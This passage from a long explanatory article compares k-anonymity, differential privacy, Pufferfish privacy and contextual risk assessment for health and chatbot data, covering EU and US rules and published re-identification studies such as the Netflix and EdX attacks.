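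*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains that the odds formula holds for an attacker who already knows everyone else's record, but for other attackers only under further assumptions, such as that other people's records are unrelated to the woman's. Otherwise, the attacker could learn something general from the statistic that also applies to her, as with Mary and the smoking study.

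*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) avoids the condition by comparing what an attacker concludes when the data includes Mary with what he would have concluded without her. Suppose a study without Mary would raise her insurer's estimate that she has lung disease from 2% to 10%. If the researchers include her and publish with ε = 0.1, the estimate will stay between 8% and 12%. The limit applies twice because her record could make the result more likely if she is ill and less likely if she is not. Differential privacy does not prevent the rise from 2% to 10%, which comes from the study's finding. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies the same kind of comparison to the 2020 US census, again without assuming that people's records are unrelated.

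### Answering a survey with a coin

Survey researchers had a differentially private method forty years before the definition existed. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response* for questions people may not want to answer honestly. Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have ever used an illegal drug. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

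A person who has used drugs says yes three times in four, and a person who hasn't says yes one time in four. Each answer is therefore three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e<sup>ε</sup> = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that a person had used drugs, seeing a yes should raise that estimate to 2.9%. The researcher can get a different ε by having people answer truthfully e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1) of the time.

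The researcher can still estimate p, the overall share of users, because the expected share of yes answers is ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2. If 4,000 of the 10,000 people say yes, then 0.40 = ¼ + p/2, so the estimated p is 30%, or 3,000 people. The coins give this estimate a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of about 87 people.

### Adding noise to a count

A hospital that already holds everyone's records can publish a far more accurate count. Suppose it wants to say how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, a figure that Dwork and her co-authors call the count's *sensitivity*. The hospital adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has the density

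h(y) = (ε/2) × e<sup>−ε|y|</sup>

This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Suppose the true count is 130 with Mary and 129 without her. Any published number's distances to 130 and 129 differ by at most 1, so the two densities at that number differ by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, as the definition requires.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise (√2/ε) | Range of 95% of published counts if the true count is 130 |
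|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 127 to 133 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 100 to 160 |

The size of the noise doesn't depend on how many patients the hospital has. At ε = 0.1, an error of 30 could ruin a comparison between two wards with 130 patients each, but it is only about 0.2% of a count of 13,000. For the three women in their fifties with diabetes, the published count could easily be 20 or −10. The noise is meant to hide groups this small while leaving large ones visible.

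Other statistics need noise in proportion to their sensitivity. If one patient's bill could add $500,000 to the hospital's total, the noise needs a scale of $500,000/ε. To reduce the noise, the hospital would probably count only the first $20,000 or so of each bill and accept a total that is somewhat too low. In a table that counts patients by age band and diagnosis, each patient belongs to one cell, so adding noise with scale 1/ε to every cell gives the whole table ε-differential privacy. Dwork pointed out in 2006 that treating each cell as a separate question would require far more noise.

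A noisy table answers the questions its designer had in mind. Dwork and colleagues proved that no single differentially private release can answer every simple counting question about a file, unless the number of people in the file grows exponentially with the number of facts about each. Few researchers would ask the difficult questions in the proof, such as how many patients have an odd number of the traits on some list. Even so, a hospital that now gives out a k-anonymous file for general use can't expect a differentially private file to serve every future study equally well.

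### What happens after publication

Once the hospital has published a differentially private result, nobody can weaken its guarantee by processing it further. Let g be any such processing step, such as rounding the result, matching it with a voter list or giving it to an AI model. The output of g falls in a set S exactly when the hospital's result is one that g turns into a member of S. The definition already limits the probability of getting such a result, so the output of g has the same ε. Removing the names did not protect Governor Weld against matching with a voter list. The argument assumes that g has no further access to the original file. If it does, its output is a new release.

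Each new release weakens the guarantee by an amount that anyone can calculate. Suppose Mary's data can change the probability of one result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε₁</sup>, and the probability of another, with fresh noise, by at most e<sup>ε₂</sup>. Her data can then change the probability of getting both by at most the product, e<sup>ε₁ + ε₂</sup>. This adding up of ε values is called *composition*. It also holds when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

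The hospital could therefore have given each research team a table of noisy counts at ε = 0.5. The record of the man with epilepsy would then have changed the probability of any pair of tables by a factor of at most 2.72, no matter how the age bands overlapped. The same limit would have applied if two hospitals had released the tables without coordinating.

Many data holders set a limit on total ε in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and stop answering when they reach it. Suppose an analyst asks for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 each. Averaging the answers cuts the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.4, but the 100 answers use a total ε of 10. A single answer at ε = 1 would have been just as accurate. Adding the ε values overstates the leakage when there are many small releases. A 2010 theorem by Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan gives a total of about 6.3 for those 100 answers under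 the version with δ, if δ is one in a million.

No accounting rule can make the privacy budget last forever, because Dinur and Nissim's attack works against any system that gives enough accurate answers. Dwork accepts this and says research aims to postpone the point when the data is used up. She also calls the choice of ε a social question, since a person's privacy losses add up over a lifetime across many databases. Two hospitals can each keep to a budget, but nobody tracks the total loss for a patient who has used both.

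### What counts as one person's data

The definition compares files that differ by one person's data, but the data holder decides what counts as one person's data. This *privacy unit* could be a single word, a record, a conversation or everything from one user, and the same ε gives very different protection in each case.

Suppose a chat provider publishes statistics about its users' conversations with ε = 0.1, and its privacy unit is one conversation. Removing one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, so removing all 80 conversations of one user can change it by a factor of up to e<sup>8</sup>. A reader who saw only "ε = 0.1" might think that the statistics could raise a 1% suspicion about her to at most 1.1%, but the guarantee allows 97%. The provider could fix this by using at most five conversations from each user, which would reduce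 her total ε to 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to groups, so five relatives who all join a study have a joint limit of 5ε. Dwork expected the guarantee to break down for large groups, because statistics are meant to reveal facts about large groups.

### Who adds the noise

In the *central model*, a trusted curator, such as the hospital, holds the exact records and adds noise to the results it publishes. The guarantee covers only those results, so a thief or a dishonest employee could still read the exact records. In *local differential privacy*, each person's data is randomized before they share it, as in the coin survey, so nobody else ever holds the true answers or can leak them.

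Local randomisation is much less accurate than having a curator add the noise. With ε = ln 3, a curator's noisy count has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the coin survey of 10,000 people had one of 87. The gap grows with the square root of the number of people, because each person adds noise, whereas a curator adds it only once. For a company with many millions of users, the error is still small as a share of the total. Google adopted local randomisation for statistics from its browser in 2014, and Apple did so for usage trends in 2016. The US Census Bureau, which already had legal authority to hold exact answers, used a form of the central model for an online map of where people live and work.

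If users trust the provider but not the public, the provider can act as curator and add noise to its statistics or to the training of a model. If they don't trust the provider, they have to add noise to the prompt before it leaves their device. Under strict local differential privacy, a question about a rash and a question about tax would produce almost the same range of messages, so the answer would be useless. Metric differential privacy relaxes this requirement by making similar texts hard to tell apart while letting dissimilar ones be distinguished more easily.

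### Making no assumptions about the attacker

The best argument for differential privacy is that the data holder doesn't have to guess what anyone else knows, as the hospital must when it chooses the quasi-identifiers for k-anonymity. Differential privacy compares two runs of the same procedure, one with Mary's record and one without, and limits how much her record can change the result. That limit stays the same even if the attacker has the voter list, next year's tables or a stolen copy of everyone else's records.

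Dwork supports this with famous failures from the field's history, including Weld's hospital record, search queries released by AOL and film ratings released by Netflix. She blames the rules themselves rather than any failure to follow them, because they ignored information from other sources. Cryptographers were once stuck in a similar cycle of proposing a scheme, seeing it broken and proposing another, and precise definitions helped them escape.

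The guarantee also covers harms nobody has thought of, because it applies to every possible result and therefore to anything someone might do because of a result. Suppose a man has a 5% chance of being refused insurance if he stays out of a study. If he joins and the researchers publish with ε = 0.1, his chance can be at most about 5.5%, whatever method the insurer uses. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar extended this reasoning to any outcomes a person values or fears, showing that taking part can change the expected benefit or harm by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>.

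The curator can also publish the whole procedure, including the exact distribution of the noise. This gives attackers nothing beyond what ε already allows, and it lets researchers correct for the noise, as in the drug survey.

All this depends on a small ε and a sensible privacy unit. The guarantee is also relative. Dwork warned in 2006 that damaging information about a person may still be disclosed, though that person's own data will have contributed very little to the disclosure.

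### When other people's records give someone away

That warning matters most when people's data is connected. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical file on an infectious disease. If Mary has the disease, her husband and children probably have it too. Deleting her record leaves theirs, so the file still contains strong evidence about whether she has the disease.

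The effect on a noisy count can be large. Suppose an attacker knows that either everyone in Mary's household of five is infected or nobody is. Her infection then changes the count by 5 instead of 1. At ε = 1, the attacker's odds that she is infected can rise by a factor of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, which would raise a 1% suspicion to 60% instead of 2.7%.

Supporters can reply that, as in the smoking study, Mary's own record made little difference, and the attacker would have reached much the same conclusion if she had stayed out. This reply is consistent but less convincing here, because the smoking study set out to find a general link between smoking and cancer, whereas these researchers had no need to reveal whether a particular household is infected. The hospital could make the household its privacy unit and use five times as much noise. But if the disease can spread from anyone to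 anyone, the unit becomes the whole file, and the count is too noisy to be useful.

In 2012 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed an alternative called *Pufferfish privacy*, which takes such connections into account. The data holder lists pairs of statements that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as "Mary is infected" and "Mary is not infected". The data holder also lists the beliefs an attacker might hold about the whole file, including how infection spreads within a family. For each pair of statements s₁ and s₂, each belief θ and each possible result ω, the procedure must satisfy

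Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

The vertical bar means "given". Data is a file drawn at random according to θ, so the probability now includes both the noise and the attacker's uncertainty about everyone's records. The attacker's odds that Mary is infected can then rise by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, even after accounting for her relatives. If the list consists of every belief under which people's records are unrelated, Pufferfish privacy becomes ordinary differential privacy.

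This protection again requires guessing what attackers believe. It can also fail when a data holder releases data more than once. Bai and colleagues construct an example that works with as few as three people, each independently infected with probability one half. A procedure tosses a coin. On heads, it publishes whether person 2 has the same status as person 1, and whether person 3 does. On tails, it publishes whether the number of infected people is odd or even.

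Either result leaves each person's chance of infection at exactly 50%, so the leakage is zero by the Pufferfish measure. But an attacker who runs the procedure until it has given both kinds of result, which takes three runs on average, learns everyone's status. For example, if person 2's status matches person 1's and person 3's doesn't, then either persons 1 and 2 are infected or only person 3 is, and the attacker can tell which from whether the number of infected people is even or odd. Differential privacy would have forbidden even a single run, because changing one person's status turns an odd number into an even one and makes a possible result impossible.

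Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, and a sensible hospital would never use such a procedure. Their more general result is that the problem has essentially one cure. If the values of ε are to add up under Pufferfish, and later processing is not to spoil this, the procedures have to obey limits of the same form as those in differential privacy. They therefore suggest starting with a differentially private procedure and calculating how much Pufferfish protection it gives:

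ε<sub>Pufferfish</sub> = b × ε<sub>DP</sub> + a

In a file with one fact per person, b is the number of people whose data is closely tied to Mary's, including her own. The term a limits what everyone else's data reveals about her. Suppose b is 5, for her household, and a is 0.2. Her infection then changes the probability of the rest of the file by a factor of at most e<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22. A count with ε<sub>DP</sub> = 0.1 has a Pufferfish ε of 0.7. Three such counts have a total Pufferfish ε of 1.7 rather than 2.1, because a is added only once.

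Estimating a and b requires knowing how the disease spreads. If the true a is 0.3 higher than the estimate, the Pufferfish ε is at most 0.3 higher too, so an error here does limited damage. But for a disease that spreads through a whole town, a and b can't both be small, and the hospital again has to choose between strong protection and a useful count.

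## Judging the risk of each disclosure in its context

A table's k and a procedure's ε stay the same whoever receives the result. Many privacy officers and regulators therefore think these numbers leave out much of what determines the risk, which they see as depending on the combination of the data, the recipient and the controls on that recipient. The data holder should assess each disclosure separately and, where possible, have someone attack the data before it leaves.

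### The same file in different hands

Khaled El Emam, a Canadian health-data researcher, writes the risk to a patient as a product:

Pr(re-identification) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(success | attempt)

k-anonymity limits only the second factor, to about 1/k. Suppose the hospital gives its 3-anonymous file to one research team, under a contract that forbids any attempt to identify patients. If the hospital puts the chance that somebody tries anyway at 5%, the risk to a patient is at most 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7%. If the hospital posts the file online and an attempt is nearly certain, the risk is up to 33%, and the hospital would need a k of 60 to bring it back to 1.7%. Someone who compared only the values of k would think the research team's copy was the more dangerous one.

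Controls of this kind also exist for third-party models. Business contracts with AI companies commonly bar the provider from training on the customer's data, and some require it to delete the text once it has answered. The training ban keeps a patient's history from surfacing in answers to other people, and deletion leaves nothing for a later intruder to steal. Access limits and logs reduce the number of employees who could read the text before it is deleted. Because these controls leave the prompt unchanged, they don't make the answer worse, as coarsening and noise can.

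Users' needs also differ. Ganesh, More and colleagues describe three invented users in *A Unified Framework for Prompt Privacy is Elusive and Misleading*. Avery wants a rough marathon training plan and worries about targeted advertising. Sasha works with confidential company documents, needs accurate answers and strong protection, and would accept almost any other drawback to get them. Tao wants quick help with the English in casual emails. Software that strips out names and other identifiers may be enough for Tao, but Ganesh and colleagues judge it unsuitable for Avery and Sasha. The researchers want developers to test each tool in each setting, because a tool sold as protection for everything can give people a false sense of safety.

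The weak point of the approach is the 5%, because the hospital can measure how often an attack succeeds but can only guess how often someone will try one. A contract also doesn't bind someone who steals the data.

### A list or an expert

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share patient data without the patients' permission if it meets either of two standards. One is a fixed rule, and the other is a case-by-case judgement.

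Under the *Safe Harbor* route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and every part of a date except the year. It can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and exact ages up to 89. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Removing full birth dates and ZIP codes would have defeated Sweeney's search for Governor Weld, which needed both. But the list doesn't cover combinations of the remaining details. The hospital could release the exact age, sex and diagnosis of all ten patients from the earlier example, including the 83-year-old man, although no two of them are the same age.

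The other route is *Expert Determination*. Someone with statistical training must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient uses other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert must also document the analysis. An expert might therefore approve sharing exact admission dates with a research team under contract but not publishing them online. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically, so two competent experts can disagree.

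An audit can at least give the expert a number to judge. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) cites an audit that found no leftover identifiers in any of the 17 categories other than dates. The audit estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients could still be identified, through dates that the software had shifted. In a release covering a million patients, that could be up to 250 people.

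### Imagined intruders and three European tests

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells data holders to imagine a *motivated intruder*, someone who starts with no special knowledge but wants to identify a person in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people who might know more, but doesn't hack computers or commit burglary. An organisation can hire people to play this role and count how many individuals they name correctly. The basic test doesn't cover a colleague or former spouse, who would already know a lot about the person.

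The EU's regulators consider a wider range of attackers. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Depending on the case, the attackers to consider may include rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The board also warns against relying on a lack of motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify someone by accident. This warning directly challenges any estimate like the hospital's 5%.

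Since 2014 the regulators have asked whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The draft restates these as three tests:

| Test | Passed if |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of values in the data is unique to one person |
| No Linkage | nobody can match a record with other data about the same person |
| No Inference | nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that could affect an identifiable person and that depends on that person's own data |

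Six of the nine rows in the hospital's 3-anonymous table fail the first test if it is read literally, because the diagnosis then counts as one of the values. For example, only one woman in her thirties has leukaemia. The other three rows, for women in their fifties with diabetes, are identical and pass. But they fail the third test, because a neighbour who knows that one of these women is in the file learns her diagnosis.

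The inference test uses the central idea of differential privacy. One way to apply it is to produce the data twice, with and without the person's record, and check whether the conclusion can be drawn only when the record is included. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain traits often fail to repay. If the bank applies this pattern to a new customer, the old records still pass the test, for the same reason that the smoking study did not violate Mary's privacy. The board considers whether a conclusion is precise and reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, rather than setting an equivalent of ε.

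Data that fails a test may still count as anonymous, depending on who could obtain it. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients on a secure system. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, birth year and partial postcode, and that she was in the table, could link information in it to her. The institute considers whether its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers, the authorities or anyone it passes the table to would know which patients are included. It concludes that none of them would, so the risk is not realistic. If the institute posted the table online, someone who knew that a patient was included, such as her sister, could read it, and the conclusion would no longer hold.

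This reasoning is only as reliable as the institute's list. The EDPB concedes that an assessor who doesn't know what some recipient can do may wrongly judge data to be anonymous, and it recommends a safety margin. A cautious data holder can also ignore the differences between recipients and assume that everyone has access to everything. The board calls this the simplified approach and accepts that using it will sometimes mean treating anonymous data as personal.

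Regulators also have to decide how much weight to give a contract. Under the draft, a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore it. An EU competition law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, wrote to the European Commission in May that the measures planned for this case might not be enough in others. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it calls highly unique. The board can reply that it was judging one tightly regulated exchange, but other companies will find it hard to predict how much weight their own contracts will be given.

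### Coded comments sent to Deloitte

In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on whether data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, meaning that a code replaced each name and the SRB kept the key.

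Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them. The EDPS appealed after a lower court annulled its decision.

The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in a recipient's hands if the pseudonymisation prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. But the court also held that the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew at that point whose comments they were. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

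This ruling helps customers of AI companies less than it may seem to. Under the EDPB's draft, when a company processes data on a customer's behalf, regulators judge whether the data is personal from the customer's point of view. A hospital that hires an AI company to summarise coded notes is therefore still sending it personal data, even if the company can't identify any patients. For an independent research institute that decides how to use the notes, regulators consider the institute's own ability to identify people. A contract that stops the AI company from using the notes for its own purposes tends to make them personal data for the company, as they are for the hospital, so the safer contract may bring more legal duties.

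Supporters of the contextual approach think the law should reward companies for coding data. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if lawful anonymisation of this kind becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under heavier and more opaque compliance arrangements. Opponents worry about who will receive the coded data next. The EDPB's draft partly addresses this concern by treating data as personal if the recipient is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

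The European Commission tried to settle the matter by legislation in November 2025, proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have changed the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. IAPP reported that a leaked draft from February 2026 showed the member states removing the new definition. In October they agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

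Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the same position would let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it if they have a "legitimate interest", though people would keep a right to object. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can't begin before then. The EDPB's guidelines are also unfinished, and its public consultation closed on 30 October. For now, the old definition applies, as interpreted in the SRB case.

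### A description that fits one person

In 2014 EU regulators concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling someone out, but said only that differential privacy might. In 2020 Cohen and Nissim argued nearly the opposite. They said an attacker singles someone out if, after seeing the released data, he can write a description that fits exactly one record in the original file, even if he doesn't know the person's name.

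A blind guess can sometimes single out one person in a file. In a file of 365 people, the description "born on 15 April" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so rare that a blind guess would almost never succeed.

Suppose a hospital releases a file of 10,000 patients with dozens of columns, and every patient is in a group of at least 50. The program has fitted the ranges in each column closely to the people in each group. One group's combination of ranges may therefore fit only 1 in 200,000 people in the general population, though it fits 50 patients in the file. The attacker takes that combination and adds "born in the first week of March", a detail that the file no longer contains. About 1 person in 52 was born in that week, so the chance that exactly one of the 50 patients was is

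50 × (1/52) × (51/52)<sup>49</sup> ≈ 37%

The full description fits only about 1 person in 10 million. Without the file, the chance that it fits exactly one of the 10,000 patients would be about 0.1%. The file raises that chance to 37%. A larger k would barely change the result, because the attacker could add a rarer detail.

Differential privacy limits this kind of attack. Let w be the share of the population that a description fits, and n the number of patients. If the hospital left Mary out of the file, the attacker's description would be unrelated to her and would fit her with probability w. Including her can raise this to at most e<sup>ε</sup>w. Adding up the chances for all n patients gives

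Pr(singling someone out) ≤ n × e<sup>ε</sup> × w

In the example, n × w is about 0.1%, so the limit is about 0.3% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The result therefore favours differential privacy only when ε is reasonably small.

Cohen and Nissim concluded that k-anonymity does not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymous data. They treat resistance to their attack as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, so a method that resists it may still fail the law's other requirements, including those on linking and inference.

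A regulator could also doubt that the attack matters in practice. The attacker doesn't have the target's name and can't tell whether his description is one of the 37% that work. Under the EDPB's draft, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero. In one of its examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff but can't tell which results are correct, and the board doesn't count this as a breach. By that reasoning, a 37% success rate might not be enough to count as one either. Cohen and Nissim do have a strong case against the regulators' 2014 statement, which covered singling out in general, not only attacks that succeed reliably.

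### Testing protection on German hospital letters

The contextual approach uses measured attack rates where k-anonymity and differential privacy use k and ε. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) provides an example for text. It measures how well software finds identifiers, how useful the text remains, and how often an attacker can still tell who it is about, all on the same documents: 400 German hospital discharge letters, 1,268 English court judgments, 5,994 news and other texts in three languages, and 58,636 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

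The paper tests 15 detectors, eight of them large language models, and recommends combining 13. If any of the 13 marks something as an identifier, the software replaces it with a realistic false name or a label such as "PERSON". In the main attack, the attacker builds a profile of the words that usually appear around each person's name, then ranks everyone by how well their profile fits a mention the attacker hasn't seen before. A stronger attacker first trains on labelled examples from other people.

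| Result with 13 detectors | Hospital letters | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| People's names found | 99.98% | 99.06% |
| Other words left alone | 86.9% | 62.4% |
| Right person ranked first, original text | 2.73% | 71.98% |
| Right person ranked first, after replacement | 0% | 0.93% |
| The same, with a trained attacker | 0.71% | 3.94% |
| Chance of a lucky guess | 0.48% | 0.03% |

In an essay with the same title, Maier (2026) writes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". The detection results support some optimism, since the software missed only one of 2,800 mentions of people in the hospital letters. But the letters are a poor test of re-identification, because the attack barely worked on them even before the researchers replaced anything. More than half of the people appear in only one letter, so an attacker has no other letters from which to build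 a profile of them, and discharge letters all sound much alike. The preprint attributes the near-zero re-identification rates more to the letters than to the protection.

The names in the letters were not real either. The researchers had to insert them because an earlier team had removed the originals. They also left dates in place, though they acknowledge that dates can help identify patients. The software also missed some identifiers it was supposed to replace, leaving at least one in 9.5% of the letters.

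The emails, which are a better test, show that replacement cut the attacker's success from 72% to under 1%, but a trained attacker still did about 146 times better than chance. Most of the remaining risk came from missed names. Replacing a word only if two detectors agreed raised the number of names left in the emails from 152 to 1,816, and the basic attack's success from 0.93% to 5.09%.

Finding more names also means damaging more ordinary text. In the emails, the 13 detectors changed more than a third of the words that weren't identifiers. On the hospital letters, using all 15 detectors together lowered the accuracy score of software that picks out medicines by 0.020. The software scored only 0.371 on the original letters, so we can infer little from this small drop about whether a doctor would miss something. Software that recognises the sections of a letter started from a better score,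 0.749, which fell by 0.072 with false names and 0.038 with labels.

Results from one setting may not hold in another. In the news and other texts, the 13 detectors found 99% of all identifiers in English but only 61% in Arabic. The form of replacement also mattered. Given ten candidate names for a person in a court judgment, a language model chose correctly 34% of the time when labels replaced the real names and 11% when false names did. Maier and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the public judgments and that the false names misled it. But an attacker who knows the method can turn every false name back into a label, so false names add little real protection. The researchers conclude that no single score can describe how anonymous a text is. A hospital should report which identifiers survived, in which language, and what the attacker knew.

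### Whether information goes where it should

All these tests measure whether a recipient could identify someone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that privacy depends instead on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from, which she calls *contextual integrity*. To judge a flow of information, one has to know who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor in confidence about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a liver specialist, but not her employer.

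Neither k nor ε measures this. The doctor's letter to the specialist names the patient and contains no noise, so it is unprotected by either standard, yet it violates nobody's privacy. Conversely, suppose an addiction clinic sold a 50-anonymous file to a gambling company, which used it to choose which age groups and neighbourhoods to target with advertisements. The company might never identify a patient, but the patients would have good reason to feel betrayed, even if the clinic had added noise to the figures.

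The same test separates cases that look alike on a computer network. A person who asks a health chatbot about anxiety intends the chatbot's provider to receive the question. Bekos and colleagues observed that trackers on some sites also send the question to an advertising company, which changes the recipient and the purpose even though the words are the same.

Chatbots are new, and people disagree about what the norms are. Some users treat a chatbot like a doctor, while its provider may treat their messages as ordinary customer data. Nissenbaum suggests judging a practice by what its setting is for. Medicine depends on patients speaking frankly, so a practice that makes them hold back is suspect even if it has become common. This gives people a way to argue about a new practice, but they can still reasonably disagree, and software can't calculate the answer. Ganesh and colleagues add that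 the more a protection adapts to different settings, the harder it becomes for ordinary users to understand.

### When every known attack fails

The main objection to judging risk by testing is that a failed attack proves little about the next one. Even if 138 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and that estimate applies only to the method the testers used. Maier and colleagues' attackers did not try to match the dates in the hospital letters with other information, but an employer who knew when an employee was off sick might. Dwork's complaint about the cycle of broken schemes also applies here, whereas the limit in differential privacy holds for any attack.

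Supporters of testing reply that a proof covers only the procedure it describes. An attack may expose problems that a proof won't, such as a programming error, a badly chosen privacy unit or a name that a detector missed. Many useful disclosures also can't be given a strong guarantee. A doctor who wants a model to check a referral letter has to send most of its medical content, so her realistic choice is between tested safeguards and none. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it combined several layers of protection in Clio, its system for summarising users' conversations.

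They can also point out that controls limit the damage from a future attack. A hospital that learns of a new attack method can stop sending data to a research team, and a prompt that the provider has already deleted can't be attacked. The EDPB advises data holders to reassess the risk periodically for this reason. The reply is good where the recipient is known and the data doesn't last long, but poor for a public file, because strangers may have copied it and the hospital can't take it back.

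## Can anyone foresee what the recipient already knows?

A hospital that uses k-anonymity has to decide which columns a recipient could look up elsewhere. A privacy officer who judges each release separately has to estimate what the recipient knows and might find out. Both are forecasts that must hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the data. Differential privacy needs no such forecast, but it rules out publishing exact records. The choice among these approaches therefore depends partly on how well people can forecast what recipients will know, which researchers have tested by attacking data that somebody had considered safe.

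### Film ratings without obvious identifiers

Sweeney found Governor Weld's record using three columns that a careful data holder could have listed in advance. In October 2006, Netflix published a file with no such columns. It contained 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names, and Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. The company told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

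In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) measured how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. Their program compares the attacker's knowledge with every record in the file. Each matching film adds to a record's score, and rarely rated films add more. A film rated by 100 subscribers counts 2.5 times as much as one rated by 100,000. The program names a record only if its score is well above the next highest.

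| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings (2 may be wrong), dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most popular (2 may be wrong), no dates | 84% |

Netflix's alterations made little difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two people they knew in the file and compared the released ratings with the real ones. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person, and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

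In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file itself. To try a more realistic source, the researchers collected public ratings by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. Two of these users each had one Netflix record that matched far better than any other, scoring 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best. For nearly all the others, the gap was at most 2 standard deviations. One of the two matching records included private ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films, which revealed far more about the user's views than his public ratings did. The researchers could not confirm either match, and they warn that the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

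The 99% figure is still a problem for anyone who has to list quasi-identifiers. Hundreds of subscribers had rated each film, except the rarest, so a film outside that group can't identify anyone on its own. The films an attacker knows about also vary by subscriber, and a colleague might learn of several in casual conversation. Netflix would have had to treat every film as a quasi-identifier, and coarsening thousands of columns until subscribers' records matched would have left little to learn from.

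### When experts make the list

Defenders of k-anonymity could reply that Netflix never used it. El Emam and others argued that most successful attacks had exploited poorly protected data. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) therefore chose a dataset that specialists had prepared. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students who took their online courses on EdX. The specialists, advised by the universities' lawyers, set k at 5 to comply with US student privacy law.

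The team recognised that outsiders might know a student's gender, birth year, country, courses and number of forum posts. But it checked these details one course at a time and the list of courses separately, so it did not allow for someone who knew about several courses at once. When Cohen combined all the columns the team had listed, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Some students had left out details such as gender or birth year, which makes a match less certain. Even allowing for that, 9,125 were unique.

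Cohen then acted as an employer checking job applicants. He paid $119.95 for a month of recruiter access to LinkedIn and searched by hand for 135 students whose course certificates made them especially easy to find. He identified three and learned that each had failed to complete a course. He was 90–95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them with the students, because his university's ethics board had told him not to contact them.

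### Treating every column as identifying

A data holder could avoid having to predict what the recipient already knows by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, including the diagnosis. Cohen showed that even this can fail. In a *downcoding* attack, the attacker reverses some of the coarsening by reasoning about why the software applied it.

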